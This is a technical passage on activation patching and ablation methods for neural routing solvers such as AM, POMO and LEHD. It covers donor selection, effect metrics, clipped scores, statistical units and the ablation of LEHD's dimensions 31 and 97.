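
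Such edits also have the advantage of producing ordinary inputs. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda recommend corrupting a prompt by swapping words for similar ones. They have tentative evidence that some other methods push the model into unfamiliar behaviour, and they suspect that this makes the resulting claims unreliable. They tested only language models, but the concern seems to carry over. Moving a node within the unit square still gives a normal training input, whereas adding random noise to the node's vector may produce a vector that no position would.

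Askari and colleagues moved several nodes at once. They let the solver continue from its second choice, $a'_1$, to find the nodes $a'_2, \dots, a'_5$ that would follow, and shifted each of these towards its predecessor on that route:

$$x_{a'_i} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,x_{a'_i} + \alpha\,x_{a'_{i-1}}.$$

The two immediate candidates stayed in place, so their distances from the current node didn't change. The comparisons were moving the later nodes away from each other, moving them in random directions, and moving a node much further along the route. The experiment patched no activations and shows only that the scores depend on where later nodes lie. But pairs of instances like these can also supply donors for patching, and researchers have used pairs of slightly altered chess positions this way.

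It is safer to change the demand of an unvisited customer, because changing a visited customer's demand also changes the remaining capacity. Even an unvisited customer causes a problem if its new demand exceeds the remaining capacity, because the mask then removes it from the candidates and sets its score to $-\infty$ whatever the network computes. This happens, for example, when 5 units of capacity are left and the demand is raised from 4 to 6.

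Some solvers take a table of travel costs instead of coordinates. *Beyond Solving* (2026) discusses one, RRNCO, which uses distances and durations that can differ by direction of travel and has separate vectors for a node's incoming and outgoing connections. With this input, a researcher can change a single cost and leave the others alone, which is impossible for points in a plane. *Beyond Solving* produces its own counterfactual labels by modifying an instance or planned route, solving again and measuring the new cost. These labels describe how a change affects the problem, whereas patching measures the effect on the network's own decision.

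Rotations and reflections are most useful for testing features that they should not change. If a component carries distance, its value should be about the same in an instance and in a copy turned by 90°, and swapping the two values should have little effect. A component that carries absolute position should fail this test. But a component that the solver ignores would pass, so the researcher also needs a test in which the distance changes and patching should change the scores. Before patching, the researcher should also check that the solver makes the same choice in both versions of the instance, because these solvers are so sensitive to orientation.

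Reflection causes an extra problem for POMO. Its tours run clockwise, so the mirror image of a partial tour runs anti-clockwise, a state POMO rarely produces. LEHD should be less affected because it trains on stretches of tour in both directions.

Donors from other instances are varied and easy to obtain, but their nodes have no natural pairing with the nodes of the instance being patched. A researcher can match nodes by role (current node with current node) or by rank (third-nearest candidate with third-nearest candidate). The matched nodes will usually differ in most other respects, so the researcher can't tell which difference changed the scores. Averaging over many donors helps only if the donors are grouped by the feature of interest.

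Taking a donor node from the same instance avoids much of this, because both vectors come from one encoder run and the candidates and mask don't change. Askari and colleagues used this design to replace the start node's vector, choosing donors from the visited nodes by their distance and direction from the current node. An unvisited donor would give the start node the same vector as a candidate, as if the two nodes lay at the same point. Restricting donors to visited nodes leaves few of them early in the tour, and for a solver such as POMO they will tend to lie in the part of the square already covered by the route.

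### Which run receives the patch

Activations can be patched in either direction between a clean run and a corrupted run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda call copying clean activations into the corrupted run denoising, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run noising. Denoising is used to find components whose clean activations restore the original behaviour, and noising to find components whose corrupted activations break it. *reward-lens* describes denoising as a measure of sufficiency and noising as a measure of necessity.

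Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by 3 points in the original instance and trails by 1 after a researcher moves A further away. If two attention heads pass on A's distance and either is enough to preserve the lead, noising one head has no effect because the other still carries the original value, but denoising one head restores the full lead. If the lead instead requires both heads, noising either one destroys it, while denoising either one alone has no effect.

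Patching shows that a component is necessary or sufficient only relative to the rest of the run, and only for what differs between the two instances. If both instances have the same remaining capacity, patching in either direction can't show where the network represents it, and a null result for a component doesn't mean it is unused.

In routing, the "corrupted" instance, with A moved away, is as valid as the "clean" one and has its own best next stop, so it makes sense to run the experiment in both directions. For the TSP, the pair can also be used to test the code. If both runs are forced along the same route, copying every encoder vector from one run to the other must reproduce the donor run's scores exactly, because the decoder receives no other information about the instance.

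### How a node's vector reaches the scores in AM

A node's role at each step determines the paths by which its encoder vector reaches AM's scores:

| Role in the TSP | Mean of all nodes | Context slot | Attention key and value | Key in final comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current node | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Start node | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Other visited node | Yes | No | No | No |

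In a 100-node instance, a visited node that is neither the start nor the current node therefore affects the scores only through its 1% share of the mean. At the second step, the start node is also the current node and fills both slots. According to Askari and colleagues, POMO adds projections of the start and current vectors, while AM also includes a separate vector for the whole graph. If this is correct, POMO has fewer paths to the scores, and overwriting a visited node in the middle of the route would change nothing.

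In the CVRP, AM's depot is a candidate whenever the vehicle is elsewhere, and it fills the context slot only when the vehicle is at the depot. Patching the depot's vector mid-route therefore mostly changes the probability of returning at that step, and is not equivalent to patching the start node in the TSP.

Patching the whole encoder vector combines all these paths, whereas narrower sites separate them. If a researcher changes only candidate $j$'s key in the final comparison, the query stays the same and only $j$'s score moves:

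$$\Delta u_j = 10\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{k}'_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right].$$

Changing $j$'s value vector in the attention layer changes the query, which can change every candidate's score. Changing $j$'s key in that layer alters how much weight $j$ receives but not what it contributes per unit of weight. A patch to the context affects the decision for the whole candidate set, so it suits claims about the vehicle's position or capacity better than claims about one candidate.

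Individual attention heads are an even finer site. AM and LEHD both use eight heads per attention layer. Each head produces 16 numbers for a receiving node, and the layer projects the heads' outputs and adds them together. A head's output always has the same length, so you can patch it between states with different numbers of candidates. You can't do this with its attention weights, because the head has one weight for each node it attends to.

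Overwriting a node's vector before AM's last encoder layer also affects the other nodes' vectors, which makes a large effect harder to attribute to one node. AM's encoder also uses batch normalisation, which rescales vectors using the whole batch of instances during training. Patching experiments need its fixed evaluation setting, since otherwise a change to one instance could affect the others.

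Similarly, in LEHD's decoder, a patch to a candidate after layer 1 can still influence all the other candidates through five more attention layers, while a patch after layer 6 affects only that candidate's score. The start and current nodes have no score of their own, so overwriting their vectors after layer 6 must have exactly zero effect, and any measured effect means there is a bug in the code.

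### Patches for one step and for the rest of the route

All three solvers reuse their encoder vectors, so an overwritten vector persists until someone restores it. Askari and colleagues replaced the start or current node's vector with an average and restored the original after each step, which let them measure the effect at every step of the original route. Leaving the patch in place measures a different effect, because the route can change and later decisions then come from states that the clean run never reached.

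The role of the patched node also changes over time. If a researcher overwrites a candidate's vector in AM at step 10 and the solver selects that node at step 15, the altered vector is a candidate for six decisions and the current node's vector at step 16. After that, it affects decoding only through the mean of the node vectors. In LEHD, it drops out of the decoder after step 16. A patched start node keeps the same role until the end of a TSP tour. A difference between the two patches' total effects on tour length would therefore partly reflect how long each was active.

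Three designs separate these effects. Patching one step and then decoding normally shows the consequences of a single altered decision. Reapplying the patch at every step while forcing the original route shows how strongly the patch affects each decision. Reapplying it at every step while decoding freely shows the combined result. In POMO's usual setting, a persistent patch also affects all 100 rollouts because they share one set of encoder vectors. Each node is the start of one rollout and a candidate in the other 99.

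The timing of a patch also matters, because a program can compute AM's keys, values and mean once per instance from the encoder's output alone. If a researcher overwrites a node's vector after that, the stored keys, values and mean don't change, and the patch reaches only the context slots. A candidate's representation would then appear to have no influence on that candidate's score.

### How much a donor from another instance can add

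A donor changes a decision only if its activation differs from the one it replaces. Askari and colleagues measured how similar LEHD's vectors are across random 100-node instances at the same step, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table shows the averages for the current node, the start node (the depot in the CVRP) and a random unvisited node:

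| Layer | TSP, current | TSP, start | TSP, random | CVRP, current | CVRP, depot | CVRP, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Decoder 1 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Decoder 2 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Decoder 3 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Decoder 4 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
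| Decoder 5 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Decoder 6 | – | – | – | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Vector similarity is the same for all three roles in the encoder, as expected, because the encoder runs before any node has a role. In the TSP, the current node's vectors become much more alike from the second decoder layer on, even though the nodes are in different places. Askari and colleagues suggest that LEHD moves the current node's vector into a shared region that serves as a stable reference for the next decision.

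A current-node vector patched in from another instance may therefore bring little new information in the middle of the decoder. If two vectors have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times that length. This factor is about 0.48 for the current node after layer 4, compared with 1.12 for a random candidate there and 1.27 for the current node in the encoder. A weak patching effect after layer 4 could mean that the solver makes little use of the vector, or that the donor was too similar to the original.

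The vectors could still contain information about their instance even when their cosine similarity is high. A few large dimensions with nearly constant values could produce the high similarity while the other dimensions differ freely. LEHD has no normalisation to prevent this. Subtracting the average vector for the same role and step before comparing would show how much of the similarity comes from this constant part. It also helps in choosing donors. Donors give the patch a fair chance of changing the decision if, after this subtraction, their vectors differ most from the recipient's, and if their distance or direction differs in a known way.

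## Measuring the effect on one decision and on the whole route

A patch changes the candidates' scores at one step, and if the solver then continues on its own, the rest of the route may change too. Researchers need separate measures for the two effects because a patch can shift every score without altering the choice, and one altered choice can reorder all the remaining stops.

### One decision

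Suppose a solver is choosing between three candidates, A, B and C, and a researcher patches one component:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Patched score | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Clean probability | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Patched probability | 0.384 | 0.573 | 0.043 |

Let $z$ and $p$ be the clean scores and probabilities, and $\tilde z$ and $\tilde p$ the patched ones. The drop in probability of the clean choice is

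$$D = p(A) - \tilde p(A) = 0.705 - 0.384 \approx 0.32.$$

$D$ measures how much less likely the solver has become to repeat its own earlier choice, which may not be the best one. If a patch makes the solver choose the optimal stop instead of a poor one, $D$ is positive even though the route may get shorter. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) similarly evaluates an ablated model against the intact model's predictions rather than the correct answers.

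The change in the logit gap measures how far the preference has moved from the first choice to the second:

$$\Delta G = [\tilde z(B) - \tilde z(A)] - [z(B) - z(A)] = 0.4 - (-1.0) = 1.4.$$

Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. A shift of 1.4 multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{1.4}$, or about 4, whatever the odds were before. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead compares the original answer's score with the average score of all the alternatives. This would work less well in routing, because most alternatives are distant nodes that would be poor choices, and the number of alternatives falls at every step.

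In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can shift the logit gap just by damaging the model. If all three scores became 1.0, $\Delta G$ would be 1.0, even though the solver would score the three options equally rather than favor B. They recommend also checking each option's score. In the toy decision, the patch lowers A by 0.8, raises B by 0.6 and leaves C unchanged, whereas the damage that makes all scores equal lowers both A and B and raises C.

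The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the whole set of probabilities has changed:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{\tilde p_j} \approx 0.22.$$

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is useful when the researcher has no prediction about which candidates should gain, but it doesn't distinguish a change towards the donor's decision from any other change. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) therefore tests a directional version, which for a patched route decision would be

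$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{donor}} \,\|\, \tilde p).$$

This is positive if the patched probabilities are closer to the donor's than to the original ones. In that study's language-model experiments, the directional version gave much the same results as the logit difference. In routing, both runs also need the same mask, because the divergence is infinite if one run's mask excludes a candidate that has a positive probability in the other.

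Normalised restoration measures how much of the difference between the two unpatched runs a patch transfers. With $G = z(B) - z(A)$,

$$R = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{recipient}}}{G_{\text{donor}} - G_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

If the donor run scores the candidates 1.0, 3.0 and 0.0, its gap is 2.0, so $R = 1.4/3.0 \approx 0.47$. An $R$ of 0 means the patch didn't change the gap, and an $R$ of 1 means it fully reproduced the donor's gap. The formula works for both directions of patching, but it doesn't apply to zero or mean ablation, which have no donor run.

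Restoration becomes unstable when the two unpatched gaps are almost equal. If the donor's gap were −0.95 instead of 2.0, a shift of 0.1 would give $R = 2$. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) excludes pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. Routing experiments will often produce such pairs, since moving one node slightly may barely change the decision. Excluding them is reasonable if the exclusion rule uses only the unpatched runs, but the results then apply only to edits that change the solver's gap enough to pass the rule.

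### Near-certain decisions

Probability-based measures depend heavily on how certain the solver was to begin with. The table below applies the toy patch's score changes (A down 0.8, B up 0.6) to a near-certain decision, and adds the damaged version for comparison:

| Clean scores | Patched scores | $D$ | $\Delta G$ | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 2.2, 2.6, 0 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| 8, 1, 0 | 7.2, 1.6, 0 | 0.003 | 1.4 | 0.002 |
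| 3, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.38 |

When A starts with a probability of 0.999, the same score changes reduce it by less than half a percentage point. A researcher who looked only at $D$ would conclude that the component hardly matters at that step. Counting how often the top choice changes has the same weakness, because this patch changes the top choice in the first decision but not in the second.

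Probability can also hide components that work against the model's answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda patched clean activations into corrupted runs of GPT-2 small, where the correct name had an average probability of 0.03. A harmful attention head could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03. They found two known harmful heads using the logit difference, but only one of them using probability. Routing solvers have the opposite problem, because probability can't exceed 1. If the clean choice already has a probability of 0.999, ablating a component that opposes it can add at most 0.001.

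The choice of measure can also change which part of a network looks important. Zhang and Nanda examined how GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a named subject. When they measured probability, the effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that scores for how well a subnetwork explains a behaviour vary with the type of ablation and the details of the calculation. *Weight Patching* (2026), however, located nearly the same components with KL divergence as with a measure of similarity between internal vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run, and they trust the logit difference most when the results differ.

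Askari and colleagues kept only states where the second choice had a probability above 0.20, because in most other states the second-best node is clearly poor. Moving the nodes that would follow it means little if the solver is unlikely to go there. They didn't need the filter to avoid saturation, since the logit gap, unlike probability, doesn't saturate.

A shift of 1.4 towards the second choice would swap the top two candidates in every state that passes the filter, but it might reverse very few decisions in a full tour. The close decisions may also be concentrated in certain parts of the route, or occur where both options lead to about equally good routes. If two solvers are each filtered by their own probabilities, they are also compared on different states. A study should therefore select states from the clean run alone and report what share of them it kept.

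### AM's clipped scores

In AM and POMO, the logit gap isn't completely free of saturation either. Kool and colleagues pass each raw score $x_j$ through $u_j = 10\tanh(x_j)$, and the slope of this curve is

$$\frac{du_j}{dx_j} = 10\left(1 - \frac{u_j^2}{100}\right).$$

Raising a candidate's raw score by 0.1 adds about 1 point if its score is 0, but less than 0.2 if its score is 9. The 20-point limit on the gap is much less of a problem, because a gap of 20 already means odds of hundreds of millions to one.

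Clipping also means that equal changes to two raw scores can change the gap between the clipped scores. Suppose candidates A and B have clipped scores of 9 and 8, and a patch lowers both raw scores by 0.1. The clipped scores fall to about 8.79 and 7.61, so the gap grows from 1.00 to 1.18. LEHD (Luo and colleagues) uses linear, unclipped scores, so the same patch would leave the gap unchanged.

To check for this, researchers can record the raw scores before the $\tanh$, or recover them as $x_j = \operatorname{artanh}(u_j/10)$. The clipped gap still best measures the effect on the decision, because the probabilities depend on it, but the raw gap better measures how much a component contributed. The distinction matters when comparing solvers. When Askari and colleagues moved later nodes closer together, the logit gap shifted much less in POMO than in LEHD, which they take to mean that LEHD depends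 more on later nodes. Clipping could account for part of the difference if POMO's leading candidates have clipped scores close to 10.

### The whole route

The change in the optimality gap measures what an intervention costs. If $L$ is the length of the clean route, $\tilde L$ that of the altered one and $L^*$ the best known length,

$$\Delta g = 100\,\frac{\tilde L - L}{L^*}$$

in percentage points. If the best tour has length 7.80, the clean one 7.86 and the altered one 8.02, the gap rises from 0.8% to 2.8%, a change of about 2 points. The change can be negative, because the clean route is rarely optimal and an intervention can improve it by luck.

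Askari and colleagues took $L^*$ from tours found by Concorde, an exact TSP solver. For the CVRP, they used solutions from Hybrid Genetic Search, a strong heuristic that doesn't guarantee an optimum. A slightly imperfect reference hardly affects $\Delta g$ because both routes are compared with it.

Tour length doesn't show how the route has changed. To measure that, Askari and colleagues compare the order of the nodes that were still unvisited at the time of the patch, using their longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the largest set of nodes that appear in the same relative order in both routes, even if other nodes come between them. For two orders $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ of the same $m$ nodes,

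$$S_{\text{fwd}} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\pi, \tilde\pi)}{m}, \qquad S_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\mathrm{reverse}(\pi), \tilde\pi)}{m}.$$

Suppose the clean order is 1-2-3-4-5-6 and the patched order is 6-5-4-3-1-2. Their longest shared subsequence is 1-2, so forward similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The reversed clean order, 6-5-4-3-2-1, shares 6-5-4-3-1 with the patched order, so reverse similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. Forward similarity measures how much of the original order survives, and reverse similarity shows whether the solver now visits the remaining nodes in reverse. Askari and colleagues used both measures to test whether patching the start node reverses the route.

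For two random orders of the same nodes, both similarities average roughly 0.17 with 100 nodes and 0.3 with 25, so a moderate value late in a tour, when few nodes remain, may mean very little. In the CVRP, both similarities may also be low because the altered route has few customers in common with the original.

A large change in order can cost almost nothing. Suppose a TSP solver is at node $c$, must return to the start node $s$, and visits the remaining nodes $r_1, \dots, r_m$ in reverse. All the edges between the remaining nodes keep their lengths, and only the two connections at the ends change:

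$$\tilde L - L = d(c, r_m) + d(r_1, s) - d(c, r_1) - d(r_m, s).$$

By the triangle inequality, this difference can't exceed twice the distance between $c$ and $s$. If the two nodes are close together, reversing the rest of the tour adds very little to its length, although forward similarity drops to $1/m$.

Conversely, the order can stay almost the same while the tour gets much longer, as when a solver skips one node and has to come back for it. With 100 nodes, moving one of them to the end of the order leaves forward similarity at 0.99. But if the detour is 0.7 each way, it adds about 1.4 to the tour, or 18% of a tour of length 7.8. Similarity in order is therefore a poor guide to tour length, and a stable tour length doesn't mean that the route is unchanged.

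### Fixed routes and free-running routes

The measures for a single decision require the clean and patched runs to be in the same state. To apply them along a whole tour, researchers make the patched run follow the clean run's route and compare the two runs' scores at each step. This gives an effect, $D_t$ or $\Delta G_t$, at each step, and researchers can plot these effects or average them.

If the altered model chooses its own route instead, the comparison soon becomes invalid. In the toy decision, the patched solver goes to B immediately. If the clean route reaches B four steps later, the altered run has already visited B by then, so the mask gives it a probability of zero. $D_t$ then shows a large drop unrelated to the patched component's effect at that step.

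Forcing the clean route avoids this, but leaves out the consequences of a changed choice. The solver might recover within a few steps, or the new state might be unfamiliar and lead to further mistakes. Only a free-running route includes these effects, so researchers need one to measure the change in length or order. Greedy decoding also makes the route change abruptly. In the toy decision, A leads B by 1.0, so reducing that lead by 0.9 leaves the route unchanged, while reducing it by 1.1 switches the choice to B and may change every later state.

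If a patch acts at one step only and the solver then decodes greedily, its whole effect on length comes from the choice at that step. Forcing the unpatched solver to take B would produce the same route. With a patch that stays in place, this forced run helps to separate two costs:

$$\tilde L - L = (L_{\text{forced}} - L) + (\tilde L - L_{\text{forced}}),$$

where $L_{\text{forced}}$ is the length of the route when the unpatched solver takes B at the point where the runs first part and then continues normally. The first bracket is the cost of the changed choice itself, and the second is the cost of keeping the patch in place afterwards.

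### Instances as the statistical unit

One 100-node tour provides almost 100 decisions, but they are not independent, because consecutive steps share the same layout and most of the same candidates. If a researcher patches the same tour at steps 20 and 21 and lets it continue each time, the two comparisons of node order cover nearly the same nodes. Treating every step as a separate observation makes the results look much more certain than they are.

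For $M$ instances with $T$ steps each, and an average correlation $\rho$ between the effects at two steps of the same instance, the number of independent observations is effectively

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{MT}{1 + (T-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 instances, 50 steps per instance and a correlation of only 0.2 between steps of the same instance, the 5,000 measurements carry about as much information as 463 independent ones. A standard error computed as if all 5,000 were independent would be too small by a factor of more than three.

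The simplest remedy is to average the effects within each instance, then compute the mean and its uncertainty over the $M$ averages. Askari and colleagues average in this order when they plot the direction of CVRP routes. Resampling whole instances, with all their steps, also works for measures such as LCS similarity. Filtering for close decisions may leave a dozen states from one instance and only one from another, so researchers need to state whether they weight instances or states equally.

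Comparisons between a patch and a control should use the same instances, because tour length varies between random instances regardless of the patch. Kool and colleagues did something similar during training, when they compared two versions of AM with a paired t-test on 10,000 separate instances. Askari and colleagues report their order similarities without intervals, so small differences between conditions are hard to judge, though large ones may well be real.

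Results from one trained network describe only that network, however many instances are tested. Another training run of the same solver might put a feature in a different place, or not use it at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that results from causal mediation and circuit discovery are estimates with high variance, and that researchers should test their stability. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) compares the causal scores of the most important attention heads across five independent training runs of a network trained on modular arithmetic, and finds standard deviations below 0.05. Askari and colleagues used the published version of each solver for their standard experiments, so their intervention results describe a single AM, a single POMO and a single LEHD. To attribute a difference to the architecture, researchers would need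 to repeat the interventions on several training runs of each solver and treat the trained network as the statistical unit.

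## Ablation: removing dimensions and node representations

Ablation needs no donor, so it is easier to set up than patching. Its results can still be hard to interpret because the size of the effect depends on the replacement value and on whether other components hold the same information.

Run-time ablation can also lead to the opposite conclusion from the retraining experiments that NCO papers call ablation studies. If someone retrained LEHD with vectors of 126 numbers instead of 128, it would probably solve problems about as well as before, because it could learn to store the same information elsewhere. But when Zhang and colleagues zeroed dimensions 31 and 97 in the trained model, its tours were 60% longer than the best ones. They also use "ablation" for probing LEHD's vectors from before the decoder's attention, and for a scheduling dataset with deliberately wrong labels.

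### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value doesn't depend on the input, so that nothing the component held about that input remains. Four common kinds meet this condition:

| Ablation | Replacement value | False signal it may add in a routing solver |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | A value that the component never takes in normal use |
| Mean | The average over many states | An "average" node, perhaps in the middle of the square |
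| Resample | The component's value in a randomly chosen state | A real node in the wrong place |
| Optimal | The constant that disturbs the predictions least | Whatever this constant still suggests to later layers |

Adding random noise to a vector is only a partial ablation, because the noisy vector still depends on the original.

A replacement can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion means that later layers lose information they need. Spoofing means that they receive wrong information, so they process the input as if it were a different one, or as a contradictory mixture unlike anything in training. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum by setting component $c$ to the constant

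$$v^* = \arg\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\ \mathcal{L}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,\ a_c \leftarrow v),\ p(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid s)$ stands for the model's normal probabilities in state $s$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated probabilities are from them, for example by KL divergence. The formula has no closed-form solution, so Li and Janson usually start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

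No total ablation does less damage on average than optimal ablation, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from individual constants, and none of those is below the loss at $v^*$. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete the same information as optimal ablation, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing.

The extra damage can be large. Li and Janson compared the methods on attention heads and other blocks of GPT-2 small, using the task of supplying the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 18% of the effect of resample ablation and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared the rankings with one from matched prompts that differed only in the names. Optimal ablation agreed best (rank correlation 0.91) and zero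 ablation worst (0.59). These figures come from one language task, but they are a good reason not to treat the size of an ablation effect as the amount of information removed.

Routing offers a simple example of spoofing. Before any attention, a node's vector is a linear projection of its coordinates, $W x_i + b$. The average over many nodes is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i + b) = W\bar{x} + b,$$

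which is exactly the vector of a node at the average position, close to the centre of the square. Mean ablation at this point therefore doesn't hide where a node is. It moves the node to the centre. After an attention layer the match is no longer exact, but the average vector may still resemble that of a central node.

### Dimensions 31 and 97 in LEHD

Zhang and colleagues worked on the vectors that LEHD produces after its last decoder layer. Their probes had pointed to dimensions 31 and 97, so they tried keeping only those two and, separately, zeroing them. They found these optimality gaps on 100-node TSP instances:

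| Intervention | Optimality gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Keep only 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Keep only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Keep only 7 and 78 | 384.19% |
| Zero 31 | 0.90% |
| Zero 97 | 1.80% |
| Zero 31 and 97 | 60.43% |
| Zero 98 | 0.59% |
| Zero 126 | 0.60% |
| Zero 98 and 126 | 0.62% |

Two random points in a unit square are about 0.52 apart on average, so visiting 100 of them in random order gives a tour of length about 52. The best tour has length about 7.8, so a random tour has a gap of about 570%. The solver does far better than that with dimensions 31 and 97 set to zero, so the other 126 dimensions must still contain a good deal of information about which node to visit next.

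The two control dimensions were sensible choices, since dimension 98 has large activations and dimension 126 has the largest probe coefficient outside the key pair. However, Zhang and colleagues took the coefficient for 126 from a model trained on 20 nodes and ablated one trained on 100, and dimension numbers have no fixed meaning across training runs. They also don't report the effect of zeroing dimension 69, which came second in their distance probe.

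Keeping only dimensions 31 and 97 also works on larger instances, although it widens the gap more as the instances get larger. The gap rises from 0.86% to 0.93% at 200 nodes, from 1.56% to 1.81% at 500 and from 3.17% to 3.56% at 1,000.

The result for 32 and 97 is hard to explain because the probes did not pick out dimension 32. It does not seem to be a full substitute for 31, since zeroing 31 and 97 would then have done little harm. It seems more likely that 97 can rank the candidates almost by itself, and that the dimension kept with it hardly matters as long as it does no damage. Running the solver on 97 alone and on 31 alone would settle this, but the published results include neither run. Keeping only 32 and 97 also gives a surprisingly smaller gap (0.75%) than zeroing 31 (0.90%), which leaves 32, 97 and 125 other dimensions in place. Those 125 may do slight harm once 31 is gone, or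 the difference may be noise, since the gaps are reported without intervals.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that LEHD generalises well because it relies on so few dimensions, and tested this by retraining it with a penalty that favours sparse final vectors. The gap at 1,000 nodes fell from 3.17% to between 2.87% and 3.05%, depending on the penalty's strength. On TSPLib, a standard collection of benchmark instances, three of the four strengths reduced the gap from 5.26% to about 5%, but the strongest raised it to 8.61%. The best strength also differed between 200 and 1,000 nodes. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right because ordinary variation between training runs could produce improvements this small and irregular.

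### What follows from the linear readout

With the linear readout that Luo and colleagues gave LEHD, the score of candidate $i$ in the TSP is

$$u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{128} w_k h_{ik},$$

and the gap between two candidates B and A is

$$u_B - u_A = \sum_{k=1}^{128} w_k\,(h_{Bk} - h_{Ak}).$$

Setting dimension $k$ to the same constant for every candidate makes its term in the second sum zero, whatever the constant. Zero, mean and optimal ablation therefore produce the same tours, although the choice between them mattered a lot in GPT-2. This equivalence is specific to the last layer in the TSP. In the CVRP, each customer's direct score and via-depot score use different weights. A constant then adds one amount to all the direct scores and another to all the via-depot scores, so a poorly chosen constant could make the vehicle return to the depot too often.

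The formula also explains how dimension 98 can have large activations and still be dispensable. A dimension affects the choice only if its weight isn't close to zero and its value differs between candidates, so a value of 40 that every candidate shares has no effect.

The experiment shows that the terms for dimensions 31 and 97 in the final score are nearly enough to put the right candidate first at almost every step, while the other 126 terms are not. Because no further layer follows, it is clear how the two dimensions affect the decision. One could calculate their effect on a single decision without an ablation, by multiplying the weights by the activations.

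This doesn't show that either dimension represents "distance" or "foresight". The score is a single sum, so it has to combine everything the network has computed about a candidate, including its distance and its place in the rest of the tour. Projecting every vector onto the direction of the weight list $W_O$ and discarding the rest would reproduce LEHD's choices perfectly and leave the gap at exactly 0.57%, but that wouldn't mean this direction represents distance, because it is just the direction that determines the score. LEHD is special because its score depends mainly on two of the 128 coordinates.

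A general score would also explain why both probes found these dimensions. Nearby candidates tend to score well, so a dimension that contributes heavily to the score will help predict distance. LEHD also usually chooses the optimal next node, so the same dimension will help distinguish that node from the greedy choice. Both probes succeeded and zeroing both dimensions ruined the tours, as expected if 31 and 97 are just two parts of the score.

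With dimension 31 zeroed, the solver still produces tours within 1% of the optimum, so the remaining dimensions, mainly 97, must still reflect distance fairly well. This counts against a simple reading in which 31 holds distance and 97 holds a correction for future stops. If that were right, zeroing 31 should leave a solver that plans ahead but can't tell near from far, which would be unlikely to produce such short tours.

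### Redundancy and self-repair

Zeroing dimension 31 adds 0.33 percentage points to the gap, and zeroing dimension 97 adds 1.23. Zeroing both adds 59.86 points, about 38 times the 1.56 points expected if the two effects were additive. Removing one dimension at a time would have suggested that LEHD barely relies on either.

The scores themselves do add up, since the readout is linear. The jump comes from choosing the highest one. Suppose the score terms of two candidates are as follows:

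| | A | B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term for 31 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Term for 97 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| All other terms | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Total | 14.5 | 8 | 6.5 |

Zeroing dimension 31 alone reduces A's logit lead over B from 6.5 to 3.5, and zeroing dimension 97 alone reduces it to 2.5, so the solver still goes to A in both cases. Zeroing both changes the lead to −0.5, and the solver goes to B. The two dimensions are redundant here because either is enough to keep A ahead. They needn't contain identical information, as long as both increase A's lead. The logit gap shows the effect of each single ablation even though the solver's choice doesn't change.

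The obvious remedy is to test dimensions in pairs. A vector of 128 numbers has 8,128 pairs, which is manageable for a small solver, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test exhaustively.

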